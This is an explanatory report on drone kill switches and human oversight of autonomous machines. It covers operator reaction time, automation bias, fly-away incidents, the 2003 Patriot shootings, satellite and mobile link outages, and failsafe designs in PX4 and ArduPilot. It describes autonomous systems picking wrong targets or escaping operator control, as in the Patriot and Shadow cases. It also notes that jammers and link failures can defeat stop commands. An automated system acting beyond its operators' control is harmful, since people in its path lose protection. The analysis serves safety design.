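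Time pressure strengthens people's bias toward accepting a machine's recommendations, according to research cited in an April 2026 paper on autonomous weapons by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group. ARI argues that a person with only seconds to check a recommendation tends to approve it without making a decision of their own. This matters most for a kill switch when the drone's software has chosen the wrong goal, because the operator must then overrule the drone while its own displays show nothing wrong.

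### Faults that look like normal flight

Some faults give even a fully alert operator very little to see. Suppose the survey drone has an alarm that sounds when it strays 20 metres from its route. If a fault makes the drone turn sharply sideways, it crosses that limit in 1.3 seconds. If the fault only bends its course by 5 degrees, it moves sideways at 1.3 metres a second:

time to alarm = 20 ÷ (15 × sin 5°) = 15 seconds

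By then the drone has flown 230 metres. If it was heading for people 300 metres away, it will reach them in less than 5 seconds, and the operator has not yet reacted.

A tighter limit of 5 metres would trigger the alarm sooner, after about 4 seconds. But the European planning figures allow 6 metres for errors in navigation and position-keeping, so a drone with no fault could set off a 5-metre alarm in normal flight. The designer has to weigh earlier warning against false alarms, because operators learn to ignore an alarm that often sounds without cause.

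No limit helps if the alarm depends on the faulty part. If the autopilot has the wrong position, it steers to keep that position on the route, so the operator's map shows the drone where it should be even though it is somewhere else. The same happens if an intruder falsifies the data. The "notice" step then lasts until somebody sees the drone itself or it hits something. An independent source of position, such as a second tracker with its own receiver or a person near the flight path, helps more here than a better display of the first source.

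A weapon that has picked the wrong target poses a similar problem, because its dive looks the same as a dive at the right one. Only a person who can recognise the target can notice the error. The diving munition in the earlier table left its operator 9 seconds, which is useful only if the operator has a picture of the target and knows what the picture should show.

### The cost of a false alarm

An operator who hesitates after a warning is often behaving sensibly, because real faults are rare and even a good alarm is usually wrong. If a system detects nearly every fault but raises a false alarm on one flight in 1,000, and one flight in 10,000 has a real fault, the operator gets about ten false warnings for every true one. An operator who always waits will be right about ten times out of eleven, and so will learn to wait.

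Stopping a healthy drone also does harm. It destroys an aircraft that may be expensive, and it may drop it on somebody. A simple rule compares the two risks:

stop if (chance the drone is rogue × harm if it flies on) > harm from stopping it

This example assumes that a rogue drone reaching a crowd would do an arbitrary £2 million of harm. Over an empty field, stopping it costs only the drone, say £20,000, so the operator should act if the chance that it is rogue is above 1%. Over a busy street, the falling drone could injure someone. If that raises the harm from stopping it to £500,000, the threshold rises to 25%. The warning above has a one in eleven chance of being true, so it justifies cutting the motors over the field but not over the street.

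When the drone is over the street, then, the operator has reason to look for more evidence, but each second spent looking leaves less time to act. Ordering a multirotor to stop and hover has almost no downside if the warning is false, so the operator can send that command on weak evidence and keep the kill switch for a drone that doesn't stop. This works only if there is time for two commands and the drone still responds to ordinary ones.

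Fear of a false stop also affects how equipment is designed. On the control station in Kevin Williams's experiment, the quick buttons for turning the drone needed two clicks, one to remove a shield on the screen and one to send the command. The extra click adds a fraction of a second, a much smaller drawback than that of the wiring at Goodwood, which left the drone flying if the switch failed.

### Deciding before the flight

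Most of the debate about whether to stop a drone can happen before takeoff, as it does at rocket launch ranges. Safety staff draw limits on a map beforehand, and during the flight a safety officer watches where the rocket would come down if its engine stopped. If that point crosses a limit, the officer sends the destruct command. The officer doesn't have to weigh the price of the rocket against the danger to a town, because others have already done so. The officer also isn't responsible for making the flight succeed.

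On 15 June 1993, range officers destroyed a Minuteman missile that was heading for a town during a test flight. The case shows that people can stop a fast machine remotely when conditions favour them. The officers knew which object to watch and when it would fly, they expected that it might fail, and nobody was on board. A delivery company with hundreds of flights a day can copy the range's written limits more easily than it can give each flight undivided attention.

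For drones, such limits are called abort criteria. The survey drone's criteria might require the safety operator to cut the motors, without asking anyone, if the drone is more than 10 metres off its route for 2 seconds or its position has not updated for 3 seconds. If such criteria replace the phone call to a supervisor in the earlier example and cut the decision time to 1 second, the margin rises from −2 seconds to 9 seconds without changing the drone or the radio. The limits have to come from tests, because they will also bring down some drones that are working properly, and the operator should know how many before agreeing to them.

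The criteria achieve little if the operator still has to ask permission, and pilots in the traffic experiments were strongly inclined to ask. In most of Williams's encounters, the pilot spoke to air traffic control before moving the drone. Williams concluded that training should stress turning at once when the highest alert sounds, even if that conversation hasn't finished. In NASA's radar tests, the earlier, milder alert was meant to give pilots time to coordinate with controllers, but NASA found that it delayed the drone's response without producing consistent coordination.

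Cerreta, Bruner and Snyder (2017), in *Human Factors Considerations of UAS Procedures and Control Stations*, proposed a minimum set of procedures for larger drones flying beyond the pilot's sight, because no standard existed. They define a procedure as a series of steps planned in advance and give the pilot in command final authority over the safety of the flight. But a procedure can slow a decision as well as speed it up. The one at Goodwood would have slowed it by putting an attempt to reconnect before the use of the kill switch.

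### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy fighter, killing everyone aboard. A Patriot battery is an air-defence system that can select and fire at targets under human supervision. Its crews could switch it off or take its launchers out of readiness, either before a shot, if they saw the mistake, or afterwards, to protect the next aircraft.

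In the Tornado case, the Patriot operator had less than ten seconds from detecting the aircraft to the missile's impact, according to ARI, which draws on a study by the engineering psychologist John Hawley. In that time the operator had to identify the aircraft and work out that the computer was wrong to display it as a threat. The Minuteman officers had a simpler task, since they only had to see that a missile had crossed a line.

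The army responded by keeping the launchers on standby, so that nothing would fire unless a person took a deliberate step. The second shooting happened anyway, when a tactical director ordered the launchers to ready status, meaning only to prepare them, and the system automatically engaged the target it was tracking. In ARI's account, the director either did not know this would happen or did not remember it under pressure. The safeguard depended on the director knowing what the command would do, and an operator could make the same mistake with any drone whose "stop" does different things in different modes.

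### Five seconds to approve an attack

In an April 2026 paper, ARI asks Congress to require at least 5 seconds for a human decision before any autonomous lethal engagement. Commanders could waive the rule if the mission required it, provided that Congress was notified, and defensive systems that must respond without delay would be exempt.

The 5 seconds come before an attack, while a person considers a target that the machine has proposed. They do not begin when a fault begins, and they add no time to use a kill switch once a weapon has launched or strayed. The rule could help a person catch a wrong target picked by a working weapon that is waiting for approval, but it would not help with a fly-away or an armed drone that goes wrong after a person has approved the attack.

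ARI defends the figure with research on how quickly people grasp a situation, including a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars. It argues that people need about 3 seconds to form even a minimal picture of what is happening and that their understanding keeps improving until about 7 seconds, so 5 seconds is a minimum. But ARI also writes that when an engagement lasts 10 seconds or less, as in the Patriot shootings, an operator cannot take in a recommendation and override it. If so, an operator given 5 seconds may feel responsible for a decision they didn't have time to make.

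Another difficulty is that the exemptions seem to cover defensive systems like the Patriot, which is ARI's main evidence that supervision fails under time pressure. Military critics can object from the other side that an enemy who does not pause will fire first, and that a weapon out of radio contact cannot receive human approval. ARI accepts that lost communications are the strongest military case for removing the person, but answers that a mistake is also hardest to stop when communications are lost.

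A minimum review time also does not ensure that operators review the target. An operator who trusts the machine can wait 5 seconds and approve the target without checking it. ARI concedes this and says operators also need training, displays that show the basis for a recommendation, and commanders who expect them to question it.

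## Getting the stop command to a distant drone

A stop command sent by radio travels 100 km in a third of a millisecond, so travel time is negligible over most distances. Delays come mainly from equipment that stores, relays and repeats the message, and from periods when no signal gets through.

### Four routes to the drone

The simplest route is direct radio, from a transmitter on the ground to a receiver on the drone. The delay is tiny, but the Earth's curve limits the range. Over flat ground, engineers estimate it with a standard formula, with the heights in metres:

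range in km ≈ 4.12 × (√antenna height + √drone height)

With an antenna 2 metres above the ground, an operator can reach a drone flying at a height of 100 metres from up to 47 km away. If the drone descends to 10 metres, the range falls to 19 km, so a drone that descends as it flies away can go out of range while still in the air. Hills, buildings, interference and a weak transmitter shorten the range further.

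A command can also go over the internet to a mobile phone mast and from there to a modem on the drone. This works wherever there is coverage, but phone companies aim their antennas at people on the ground. For *A Vertical Look at UAV Connectivity in the Wild* (2026), Chintareddy, Abdullah and colleagues flew drones carrying an LTE (4G) modem over the rural United States. About 80% of messages made the round trip to a server in under 0.15 seconds.

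Higher up, the modem received a stronger signal but from more masts, some of them 5 to 10 km away, and kept switching between them. These handovers happened 7.1 times a minute, compared with 2.2 near the ground. Just over half shortened the signal's round-trip time, but the worst added 275 milliseconds. Chintareddy and colleagues consider such disruption unsuitable for controlling a drone. A kill command is less demanding than steering because it has to arrive only once and a quarter-second delay seldom changes the outcome.

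Fifth-generation (5G) networks can be quicker. *Evaluating 5G Networks for U-Space Applications* (2024) measured round-trip times of 54 milliseconds at street level in a city and nearly 60 milliseconds higher up. But coverage in the air is uneven. *6G NeXt* (2026) reports a test at a German model airfield in which the link worsened as the drone flew faster and farther from the mast. The link also had weak spots that distance could not explain, so a drone may be in one when the operator needs to stop it.

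Where there are no masts, the command can go through a satellite in low orbit. SpaceX's Starlink satellites fly about 550 km up, so a signal takes less than 4 milliseconds to go up and back down. The satellites move quickly across the sky, so the drone's terminal has to switch from one to the next every few seconds. The link can fail during a switch, in a severe storm, or when something blocks the terminal's view.

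Geostationary satellites avoid the switching because they stay above one point on the equator. Each covers about a third of the Earth, but not the poles. They are 35,786 km up, so a command takes at least 0.24 seconds to reach the drone, and the reply takes at least as long. The drone also has to keep its antenna pointed at the satellite, and a mountain or its own wing can block the signal.

### The Iridium trial

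American test ranges have traditionally stopped stray drones by direct radio, which fails beyond the horizon. The Range Commanders Council, a group of US military test ranges, spent four years looking for a replacement. Its *Flight Safety System for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Operation* (2008) describes a search through more than 60 systems. The Council rejected satellites in medium and geostationary orbits because of the signal delay. It chose Iridium, a network of 66 low-orbit satellites built mainly for phone calls, as the only system that met all its requirements.

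A contractor then built a prototype. Engineers at Edwards Air Force Base in California sent termination commands and other orders to a drone flying over Maryland and received data on its condition. The flight showed that a kill command could reach a drone across the continent. Separate tests of the link measured how often a command might fail to arrive.

The receiver on the drone's side was disconnected for 3.5 of the 103.6 hours of testing. The link therefore worked 96.6% of the time, while the ranges' standard required 99.9%. In an average hour, the drone would have been unreachable for about two minutes, compared with the 3.6 seconds the standard allowed.

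The link's availability appeared to be 0.989 from the ground, but it was actually lower. When a connection broke, the ground station registered the break only after the receiver had stopped accepting data. Over the whole test, the ground station showed a connection that no longer existed for a total of 2 hours 21 minutes. An operator who pressed the kill switch during one of these periods would have had good reason to think the command was on its way.

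The engineers then added a heartbeat, which prompted the system to reconnect when a connection broke. This improved availability significantly in a single 24-hour test, though the test still included one of the rarer outages that lasted more than four minutes. Boeing, which operated the satellites, thought failed satellite radio beams probably caused these longer outages. A heartbeat can reveal such an outage but cannot repair a beam, so the Range Commanders Council suggested planning flights around beams known to be faulty.

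Even when the link worked, commands could take up to 4 seconds at busy times, and a small share took longer. The report's text wrongly gives a 96.7% chance that a command "will be delayed 4 seconds". Its chart plots the share of commands delivered within a given time, on a scale that starts at 98%, and shows that almost all arrived within 4 seconds.

The network caused these delays by storing data and resending it until the other end confirmed receipt. Without this resending, the delay would be about 0.6 seconds, but some messages would be lost. For a kill switch, the shorter delay is worth the lost messages, because the ground station can keep repeating a short command until the drone acknowledges it.

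The Council's objection to geostationary satellites looks too strict for a stop command. The satellites' height delays a command by about a quarter of a second, far less than the storage delays on the low-orbit network the Council chose. That delay each way makes a drone hard to steer by hand, but it matters little when a busy supervisor needs 20 seconds or more to respond to a warning.

### Satellite links in 2025 and 2026

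Newer satellite networks are much faster. In the flights by Chintareddy and colleagues, 95% of Starlink round trips took less than 50 milliseconds. *Experimental Evaluation of a UAV-Mounted LEO Satellite Backhaul for Emergency Connectivity* (2026) found similar delays in another test with a Starlink terminal on a drone. Delays spiked to as much as 140 milliseconds about every 13 seconds, probably during handovers. Some messages were also lost, perhaps during the same handovers.

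In the American flights, only 25 of 3,627 messages were lost over Starlink and 29 of 5,159 over the mobile network. If losses were independent, the chance of losing three Starlink messages in a row would be about one in three million. But a single outage can block every message sent while it lasts, so the length of outages matters more for a kill switch than the average loss rate.

Most Starlink outages are short. *Robust Live Streaming over LEO Satellite Constellations* (2025) recorded 3,755 of them in three months, most under 2 seconds. *A First Look at Starlink Maritime on Cruise Ships* (Zhao, Malekinasab and Pan, 2026) measured typical delays of about 20 milliseconds on two ships. One ship had an outage about every two hours (44 in 83.5 hours), and the other had nearly three an hour (364 in 131.7 hours). Most of these outages lasted a second or less.

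Many of the second ship's outages happened in port at Dubrovnik, where a bridge probably blocked part of the sky. In one, the signal collapsed for 8 seconds, until the terminal switched to another satellite at its next scheduled handover. Buildings could block a low-flying drone's signal in the same way. Bad weather can cause far longer outages. *Mapping the Storm* (2026) describes a thunderstorm with heavy rain that cut off a Starlink terminal for about an hour.

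The table shows how far each drone would travel in these times. The first is the survey drone from the earlier example, and the second is the large long-endurance drone.

| Delay or outage | Duration | Survey drone at 15 m/s | Large drone at 50 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starlink, 95% of round trips at or below | 0.05 s | 0.75 m | 2.5 m |
| LTE mobile network, 80% of round trips at or below | 0.15 s | 2.3 m | 7.5 m |
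| Geostationary satellite, shortest possible round trip | 0.5 s | 7.5 m | 25 m |
| Iridium prototype without guaranteed delivery | 0.6 s | 9 m | 30 m |
| Short Starlink outage | 2 s | 30 m | 100 m |
| Iridium prototype at busy times | 4 s | 60 m | 200 m |
| Starlink terminal near the bridge | 8 s | 120 m | 400 m |
| Long Iridium outage | 4 min | 3.6 km | 12 km |
| Starlink terminal in a thunderstorm | 1 h | 54 km | 180 km |

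With a 1-second command delay, the survey drone had a margin of 6 seconds. It could therefore tolerate the 4-second Iridium delay but not the 8-second delay near the bridge. The large drone's crew had nine minutes to notice the problem, decide what to do and send the command. They could wait out a four-minute outage if everything else took less than five minutes, but they could not wait out the storm.

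SpaceX advertises average uptime of more than 99.9%, according to Futurism, which would match the 0.999 that the test ranges required in 2008. But outages of very different lengths can produce the same average. A link that is down 0.1% of the time could fail for 3.6 seconds every hour or for almost nine hours once a year. The survey drone could survive the short outages, but if it went rogue during the long one, the kill switch would not work.

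### When the fault also cuts the link

A link's availability, the share of time it works, can overstate the reliability of a kill switch that uses it, because a link failure can itself cause a drone to go rogue. If a link worked 99.9% of the time but half of all rogue flights began because it had failed, a kill switch that shared the link would be useless in at least half of the cases where it was needed.

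Other faults can cut the link. An electrical failure can disable both the receiver and the autopilot. A drone that flies off course may leave the range of its transmitter, and one that tips over may point its antenna at the ground. In a ground test, Chintareddy and colleagues tilted a Starlink terminal 60 degrees to the south. Round trips took more than 800 milliseconds and almost no data got through. Ordinary banking and turning had little effect when drones flew under control, but an out-of-control drone can turn over completely, as the Goodwood drone had by the end of its flight.

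On 2 August 2010, a US Navy crew in Maryland lost the link to an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, about 75 minutes into a test flight. According to FlightGlobal (2010), the Fire Scout should have returned to base by itself, but a software fault made it veer north-west. It flew 23 miles (37 km) into the restricted airspace around Washington. CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace* quotes a Navy spokesman as saying the helicopter was about 40 miles from the city.

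The helicopter flew without guidance for more than half an hour, according to Defense One's *Drone helicopter violates DC airspace* (2010). The crew moved to another ground control station, which restored the link and let them land the helicopter, according to a Navy captain quoted by The Register (2010). The Navy then grounded all six of its Fire Scouts, Security Magazine reported.

The crew could recover the Fire Scout because it still responded once they had a working link, and because they had time. If it covered the 23 miles in half an hour and then headed straight for Washington, it would have needed about another 50 minutes to get there. A spare station that takes half an hour to bring into use would not help if a drone were 20 seconds from a crowd.

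On 31 January 2017, soldiers at Fort Huachuca in southern Arizona launched an RQ-7B Shadow, a 450-pound (204 kg) US Army surveillance drone, but soon lost the link and never regained control. Stars and Stripes reported that the drone flew about 630 miles (1,010 km), nearly all of it outside the Army's control. Radar tracked it for 5 hours 10 minutes before losing it near the Colorado border. Nine days after the launch, a hiker found it in a tree west of Denver with a wing missing.

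The ground station's radio had a range of only 77 miles (124 km). According to radar data, the Shadow had flown about 400 miles when the track ended, at an average of 77 miles an hour. At that speed it could have flown out of range in about an hour, and after that even a repaired transmitter at Fort Huachuca could not have reached it. Scharre told Stars and Stripes that the drone's automatic return might also have failed, and that it may have kept flying in the direction it was last pointed.

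The Army did not know the drone was still flying. After a local search found nothing, it concluded that the Shadow had probably crashed and disintegrated nearby, according to CBS News' *Army drone missing from Arizona found in Colorado*. When the crew lost the link, they lost information about the drone as well as control of it, so they had no reason to chase it with another transmitter.

### When a whole satellite network fails

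A fault in a satellite network can disconnect every drone that relies on it. In August 2025 a worldwide Starlink outage left two dozen unmanned US Navy boats drifting off California during a test. Jeans (2026) reported in *Exclusive-Starlink outage hit drone tests, exposing Pentagon’s growing reliance on SpaceX* that the outage disrupted communications and halted operations for almost an hour. A boat that loses its link can float where it is, but most aircraft need power to stay up, and a winged drone has to keep moving.

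Even without a worldwide outage, Starlink had struggled in Navy tests in April 2025 to carry all the data needed to control several boats and flying drones at once. A Navy report also found problems with radios from Silvus and a network system from Viasat. The August outage lasted an hour, but on 24 July a software fault had interrupted Starlink worldwide for about two and a half hours, according to ActuNiger's *Panne historique chez Starlink*.

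Bryan Clark, a specialist in autonomous warfare, told Jeans that Starlink's low cost and wide reach outweigh the risk of an outage. That is a reasonable case for using it to run missions, since a commander can accept that some will fail. It doesn't justify relying on Starlink alone to send a kill command, because an outage would then leave operators unable to stop any drone on the network.

A network's owner can also change the service without warning. On the night of 14 October 2026, Ukrainian drones using Starshield, the military version of Starlink, began losing their connection when they flew above a certain speed. Different units reported limits from 72 to 161 km/h, according to Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026). In AP's *What to know about Starshield and why its disruption rattled Ukraine’s forces* (2026), a Ukrainian commander said his regiment lost drones because the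 disruption, which lasted a day, cut their communications.

The cause is still in dispute. Militarnyi reported that SpaceX imposed the limits at the request of the White House. *Musk Claims Ukraine Violated Starlink Terms of Service* (Yildirim, 2026) reported that Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, said Ukraine's military had used a "loophole" in breach of the terms of service. SpaceX later blamed technical problems, according to KP.UA's *У SpaceX пояснили причини збою у роботі Starshield для України*. Whatever the cause, a speed limit on the link is especially bad for a kill switch because it disconnects the fastest drones, which leave their operators the least time to act, and a rogue drone can escape the command by speeding up.

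### How much a second link helps

A second link can help a great deal if it fails at different times from the first. For two independent links, the chance that both are down is the product of their separate chances:

chance both are down = (1 − availability of link A) × (1 − availability of link B)

If a drone had two links as poor as the Iridium prototype, each down 3.39% of the time, both would be down together 0.115% of the time. Their combined availability would be 0.9989, just short of the required 0.999. An operator sending a command would have no working link about once in 870 attempts, compared with once in 30 with a single link.

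Real links share causes of failure. If a tenth of each link's downtime comes from something that disables both, such as a dead battery, both would be down at once about 0.43% of the time, or in one attempt out of 230. Most of that comes from the shared failures, which adding more links on the same battery would not prevent. These figures also assume the stop command is sent at a random moment. If the battery failure is what made the drone go rogue, both links are certain to be down.

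At Goodwood, the controls and the kill switch failed on the same flight despite using different frequencies. Separate frequencies protect against some kinds of interference but not against a hard landing that shakes both receivers. To be independent, the second link needs its own receiver, antenna and power supply on the drone, and its own transmitter and connection on the ground. If a command centre sends both commands through one internet line, a fault in that line can block both.

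The links should also use different networks. On the cruise ships, Zhao and colleagues found that an outage at one Starlink terminal need not interrupt a passenger's connection, because the ship had several. Extra terminals would not have helped the Navy's boats when the whole network failed. Chintareddy and colleagues suggest combining Starlink with the mobile network, so one can take over when the other fails.

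The best link depends on where the drone is. SatNews (2023) reported a trial flight over Californian farmland in which Iridium's satellite link was more reliable than LTE at 1,500 feet, and the pilot preferred the aircraft's response over satellite to its response over direct radio. Iridium had a commercial interest in that result, and one flight is not enough to rank the links in general. Over a city with good mobile coverage and tall buildings that block the sky, LTE could work better than satellite.

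A satellite link with its own receiver might have helped with the Shadow, because its range would not have ended at 77 miles and it could have transmitted the drone's location. But it could have stopped the drone only if the receiver still had power and the drone still responded to commands.

The operator should send the stop command over both links at once. If the system instead tries one link and waits 5 seconds for an acknowledgement before trying the other, the survey drone flies another 75 metres during the wait. If both commands arrive, the duplicate does no harm.

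## What the drone does when told to stop

A drone falls when its power is cut, whereas a factory robot usually becomes safe. Every stop command for an aircraft creates a new danger, so designers have to choose a command whose danger they can accept and know how long it takes to work.

### Seven effects of a stop command

The table shows each effect on the survey drone from the earlier example, which flies at 15 metres a second, 45 metres up. The assumptions are that the drone can brake by tilting back 45 degrees and descend under power at 3 metres a second. Its parachute opens in 1 second and lowers it at 5 metres a second, and the wind blows at 5 metres a second. The survey drone carries no weapon or explosive, so the last two rows describe other aircraft.

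| Effect | Time to take effect | Ground at risk | Situation it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the motors | 3 s to reach the ground | A strip reaching 45 m ahead | The drone ignores its controls and the strip is empty |
| Open a parachute | 10 s to reach the ground | Up to 60 m away, partly downwind | People may be below, and the drone is high enough |
| Land at once | 1.5 s to stop moving forward, 16.5 s to reach the ground | A spot about 12 m ahead | A healthy drone over clear ground |
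| Hover or circle | 1.5 s to stop moving forward | The ground below if the battery runs out | A doubtful alarm |
| Return | 200 s from 3 km away | Everything under the route home | A healthy drone with a lost link |
| Disarm the weapon | 1 s | The place the drone was already going to hit | A munition diving at the wrong target |
| Self-destruct | 0.25 s to fire, then the pieces fall | A wide scatter of debris | A missile over a cleared range |

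If the drone is working properly, braking protects a crowd better than cutting the motors. The survey drone can brake to a hover within 12 metres, but it would travel 45 metres while falling. However, braking needs working motors, sensors and an autopilot, and one of these may have failed, whereas a drone with its motors cut will fall regardless.

A drone takes longer to come down under a parachute but lands much more gently. The survey drone would hit the ground at about 7 metres a second with a parachute, including the drift in the wind, and at about 33 without one, ignoring air resistance. Impact energy grows with the square of the speed, so the drone would hit with about 22 times as much energy without the parachute. From a height of 5 metres, however, it would reach the ground in a second, before the canopy had opened.

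Winged drones can glide after the motor is cut, so stopping them takes something more. *A Technology Survey of Emergency Recovery and Flight Termination Systems for UAS* (Stansbury, Tanis and Wilson, 2009) describes one solution, which is to set the control surfaces so that the aircraft spirals slowly down. The ScanEagle, a small surveillance drone, did this if it left its mission area. The drone stays near where the spiral began, so the crew can estimate where it will land. A drone at high altitude could instead glide out over the sea, but one flying low would come down too soon for this to help.

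Disarming a weapon prevents the explosion but not the impact. A 10 kg munition diving at 60 metres a second still has 18,000 joules of kinetic energy, far more than enough to kill someone. Self-destruction can spread the danger over a larger area. The Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025), known as RCC 319, forbids termination systems from detonating a vehicle's fuel. It suggests that, for aircraft, moving the control surfaces may be better than using explosives.

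What the command does to the drone can also affect how long the operator takes to decide to send it. *Aerospace series – Unmanned Aircraft Systems – Part 006* (2023) is a draft standard from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), usually called EN 4709-006. It includes equipment to soften the impact, partly because pilots hesitate to destroy their drones. A parachute adds 7 seconds to the survey drone's descent, but a pilot who expects to get the drone back intact may press the switch sooner.

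### Stop on command or stop on silence

A kill switch can work in two opposite ways. In a stop-on-command design, the drone's receiver leaves the power connected until a kill code arrives, so the drone keeps going if no code reaches it.

In a stop-on-silence design, the ground station transmits regular heartbeats and the drone runs a timer. Each valid heartbeat resets the timer. If the timer reaches its limit, the switch stops the drone. The operator can also stop the drone by sending a command or turning off the transmitter.

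| Situation | Stop on command | Stop on silence |
|---|---|---|
| The transmitter or receiver of the switch breaks | The drone flies on, and nobody can stop it with the switch | The drone stops when the timer runs out |
| The switch on the drone loses power | The drone flies on | The drone stops, if the relay opens without power |
| The link drops out briefly | The drone flies on, and a kill command has to wait | The drone flies on if the link returns before the timer runs out |
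| Someone jams the link with radio noise | The drone flies on, and nobody can stop it with the switch | The jammer brings the drone down |
| The link works but the drone goes the wrong way | A person has to send the command | A person has to send the command or end the heartbeat |

If the link fails, stop on silence stops the drone without the human delays. With a 5-second timer, the survey drone would reach the ground 8 seconds after losing its link, having covered 120 of the 300 metres to the spectators. But the heartbeat only confirms that the link works. A drone whose software has chosen the wrong target would keep receiving heartbeats, so the timer would not stop it.

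The length of the timer has an upper limit:

longest timer = time to harm − time to take effect

For the survey drone, the longest safe timer is 20 − 3 = 17 seconds. The timer also has to be longer than ordinary interruptions, or it will bring down working drones. If the spectators stood 150 metres away, the longest safe timer would be 7 seconds, so an 8-second outage like the one near the Dubrovnik bridge would crash an otherwise working drone. The operator would have to find a better link or move the flight.

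A stop-on-silence switch also needs enough power to stop the drone. The Range Commanders Council therefore requires a switch that reacts to falling voltage to trigger before the voltage drops too low for the rest of the termination system to work. If a unit can keep working without power for only 1 millisecond, the switch must trigger after half a millisecond.

To prevent false stops, a designer can link two receivers so that the drone stops only if both lose the signal. If each wrongly detected a lost link on one flight in 1,000, and the errors were independent, both would do so on one flight in a million. But a faulty receiver that still reports a good link can block the other from stopping the drone. The Council allows this arrangement but requires that it never block a direct command from the ground.

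How much a false stop matters depends on the aircraft. NASA (2023) warned that designers of termination systems for commercial rockets focus on making sure the systems fire. These systems lack the protections against accidental firing that are usual on crewed spacecraft, where an accidental firing could kill the crew before they escaped. On crewed flights, NASA requires that even two faults together must not set the system off. A drone over an empty range needs much less protection against false stops than one over a busy street.

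American and European standards also differ on what should happen when the switch fails. The Range Commanders Council requires a drone that flies itself to stay inside the area cleared for its flight if it loses the dedicated termination link. Under CEN's draft, losing the termination function must not automatically end the flight. The pilot can then bring the drone home with the ordinary controls, but will have a reason to do so only if they know that the switch has failed.

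Armed forces usually reject stop on silence, because an enemy with a jammer could then bring down their drones.

### The Army Research Laboratory's kill switch

The US Army Research Laboratory built a kill switch for tests in which up to eight drones fly together. The lab's earlier safety procedure assigned an operator and an observer to every drone, which became impractical as the number of drones grew. *Design and Implementation of a Wireless Kill-Switch System* (Marshall and Everson, 2019) describes a system that lets one person stop a single drone or all of them.

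Each drone carries a unit with its own battery, a radio and an Arduino, which is a small, cheap computer board. The unit controls a relay in the power supply to the drone's flight controller. On the ground, the operator has a weatherproof box with a numbered switch for each drone, another switch that stops them all, and lights that show the state of each unit.

The box sends a heartbeat 6.67 times a second, and each unit replies with its number. If a unit fails to reply to 15 heartbeats in a row, its light on the box goes out, so the operator learns of a lost link after about 2.25 seconds. The survey drone would fly 34 metres in that time.

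The laboratory chose such a long wait because replies often got lost when many units transmitted at once. The receiving radio might pick up only four replies out of eight. If each reply had an even chance of getting through, a healthy unit would miss 15 in a row about once in 33,000 tries, so false warnings would be rare. Long messages caused a worse problem. The radio crashed if 21 messages of 19 bytes arrived together, so the engineers cut every message to one byte.

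When the operator flips a kill switch, the box broadcasts the code for that drone. The unit opens its relay to cut power to the flight controller and sends back a confirmation, which turns on another light. A separate switch can restore power, but it cannot save a drone in flight because the flight controller restarts with its motors disarmed.

The heartbeat is used only to inform the operator. If the unit on the drone loses power or its link, the relay stays closed and the drone keeps flying. Like the makers of the Goodwood drone, the engineers didn't want a broken switch ever to crash a healthy drone, but here the operator can at least see from the lights that the link is lost.

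In bench tests, all eight units responded to kill commands within a fraction of a second, but the confirmation lights sometimes lagged when all eight replied together. An operator who trusted the lights might then think a command had failed when it had already worked.

The team also tested the system outdoors with three units. A truck carried one 664 metres from the box, and the heartbeat dropped out several times, each time for less than a few seconds, until someone adjusted the antenna. The radio's maker gives its range as 28 km with a clear line of sight, so the test covered only a small part of that range.

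In a test on a drone running its rotors on the ground, the switch cut power to the flight controller almost at once, but the rotors kept turning for about 2.5 seconds because the motor controllers had a separate power supply. If the rotors kept lifting the survey drone for that long in flight, it would take 5.5 seconds to come down instead of 3 and would land about 38 metres farther on.

Marshall and Everson thought the delay was probably acceptable for their purpose. They had not yet tested the switch on a flying drone and recommended testing it on every type that would carry it. They also wanted a "soft kill" that would end the flight with a controlled landing, because the existing switch almost guaranteed damage.

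### Lost links and autopilot settings

Most drones respond in some way when they lose their control link, even if their kill switch does not. Stansbury and colleagues found in 2009 that the most common response was to fly to a chosen place. There the drone could circle until the link returned, land by itself, or wait for a pilot to take over through another link. Flight planners for the Global Hawk, a large US surveillance drone, prepared emergency routes branching off every part of the main route, and more routes branching off those. Air traffic controllers could then know in advance where the drone might go.

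A return route can create a danger, because a drone that flies home in a straight line may cross a town that its outward route avoided. The Range Commanders Council's *Range Safety Criteria for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2018) tells test ranges to verify that the software for flying home keeps the drone inside its assigned airspace. If the range counts this software as a safeguard, someone must also analyse how it could fail.

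Many smaller drones use PX4 or ArduPilot, two free autopilot programs whose code anyone can read and change. The operator chooses how long the drone waits after losing its link and what it then does.

PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration* describes one timer that sets how long the pilot's signal must be missing before the autopilot treats it as lost, and another that delays the autopilot's response. While the second timer runs, the drone normally hovers or circles, which gives the pilot a chance to reconnect. Then it can return, land, stop its motors or take another chosen action. PX4 advises keeping the first timer short because a drone flown by hand keeps following the last stick position until that timer runs out.

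In releases up to 2025, the first timer defaulted to half a second and the second to 5 seconds. The survey drone would fly 7.5 metres on its last instruction before braking. PX4's separate timer for the data link to the ground station defaulted to 10 seconds. A drone flying a programmed route at 15 metres a second covers 150 metres in that time.

ArduPilot's version for winged aircraft also responds in two stages. In the same period, it waited by default 1.5 seconds before a milder first action, such as circling, and 5 seconds before a second, such as returning. ArduPilot's *Plane Failsafe Function* describes a simple test of these settings, in which the operator turns off the transmitter with the aircraft on the bench and checks whether the flight mode changes after each delay.

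Both programs let a pilot assign a switch on the remote control to stop the motors. In PX4 releases up to 2025, the pilot could restart them by moving the switch back within 5 seconds. That helps a pilot who touches the switch by accident while the drone is high up, but the survey drone would hit the ground after 3 seconds. By contrast, the Range Commanders Council's standard for termination systems requires that nobody be able to reverse a termination once it starts.

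PX4 has separate actions for stopping the motors and for "flight termination". Termination turns off the autopilot's controllers and moves every output to a preset position, which can open a parachute. If two faults call for different responses, the drone carries out the more severe one. All these functions still depend on the autopilot.

### Geofences, timers and onboard termination

A geofence can stop a drone without waiting for a person to decide and send the command. The "notice" delay falls to the time the drone takes to reach the boundary plus the time its equipment takes to detect the crossing.

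If an onboard unit cuts the survey drone's motors a quarter of a second after the drone crosses the boundary, the drone travels 4 metres before the cut and 45 metres during the fall. The boundary therefore has to be about 50 metres from the nearest people, plus an allowance for position errors. If an operator needed 11 seconds to notice the crossing, decide and send a command, the boundary would have to be 210 metres away.

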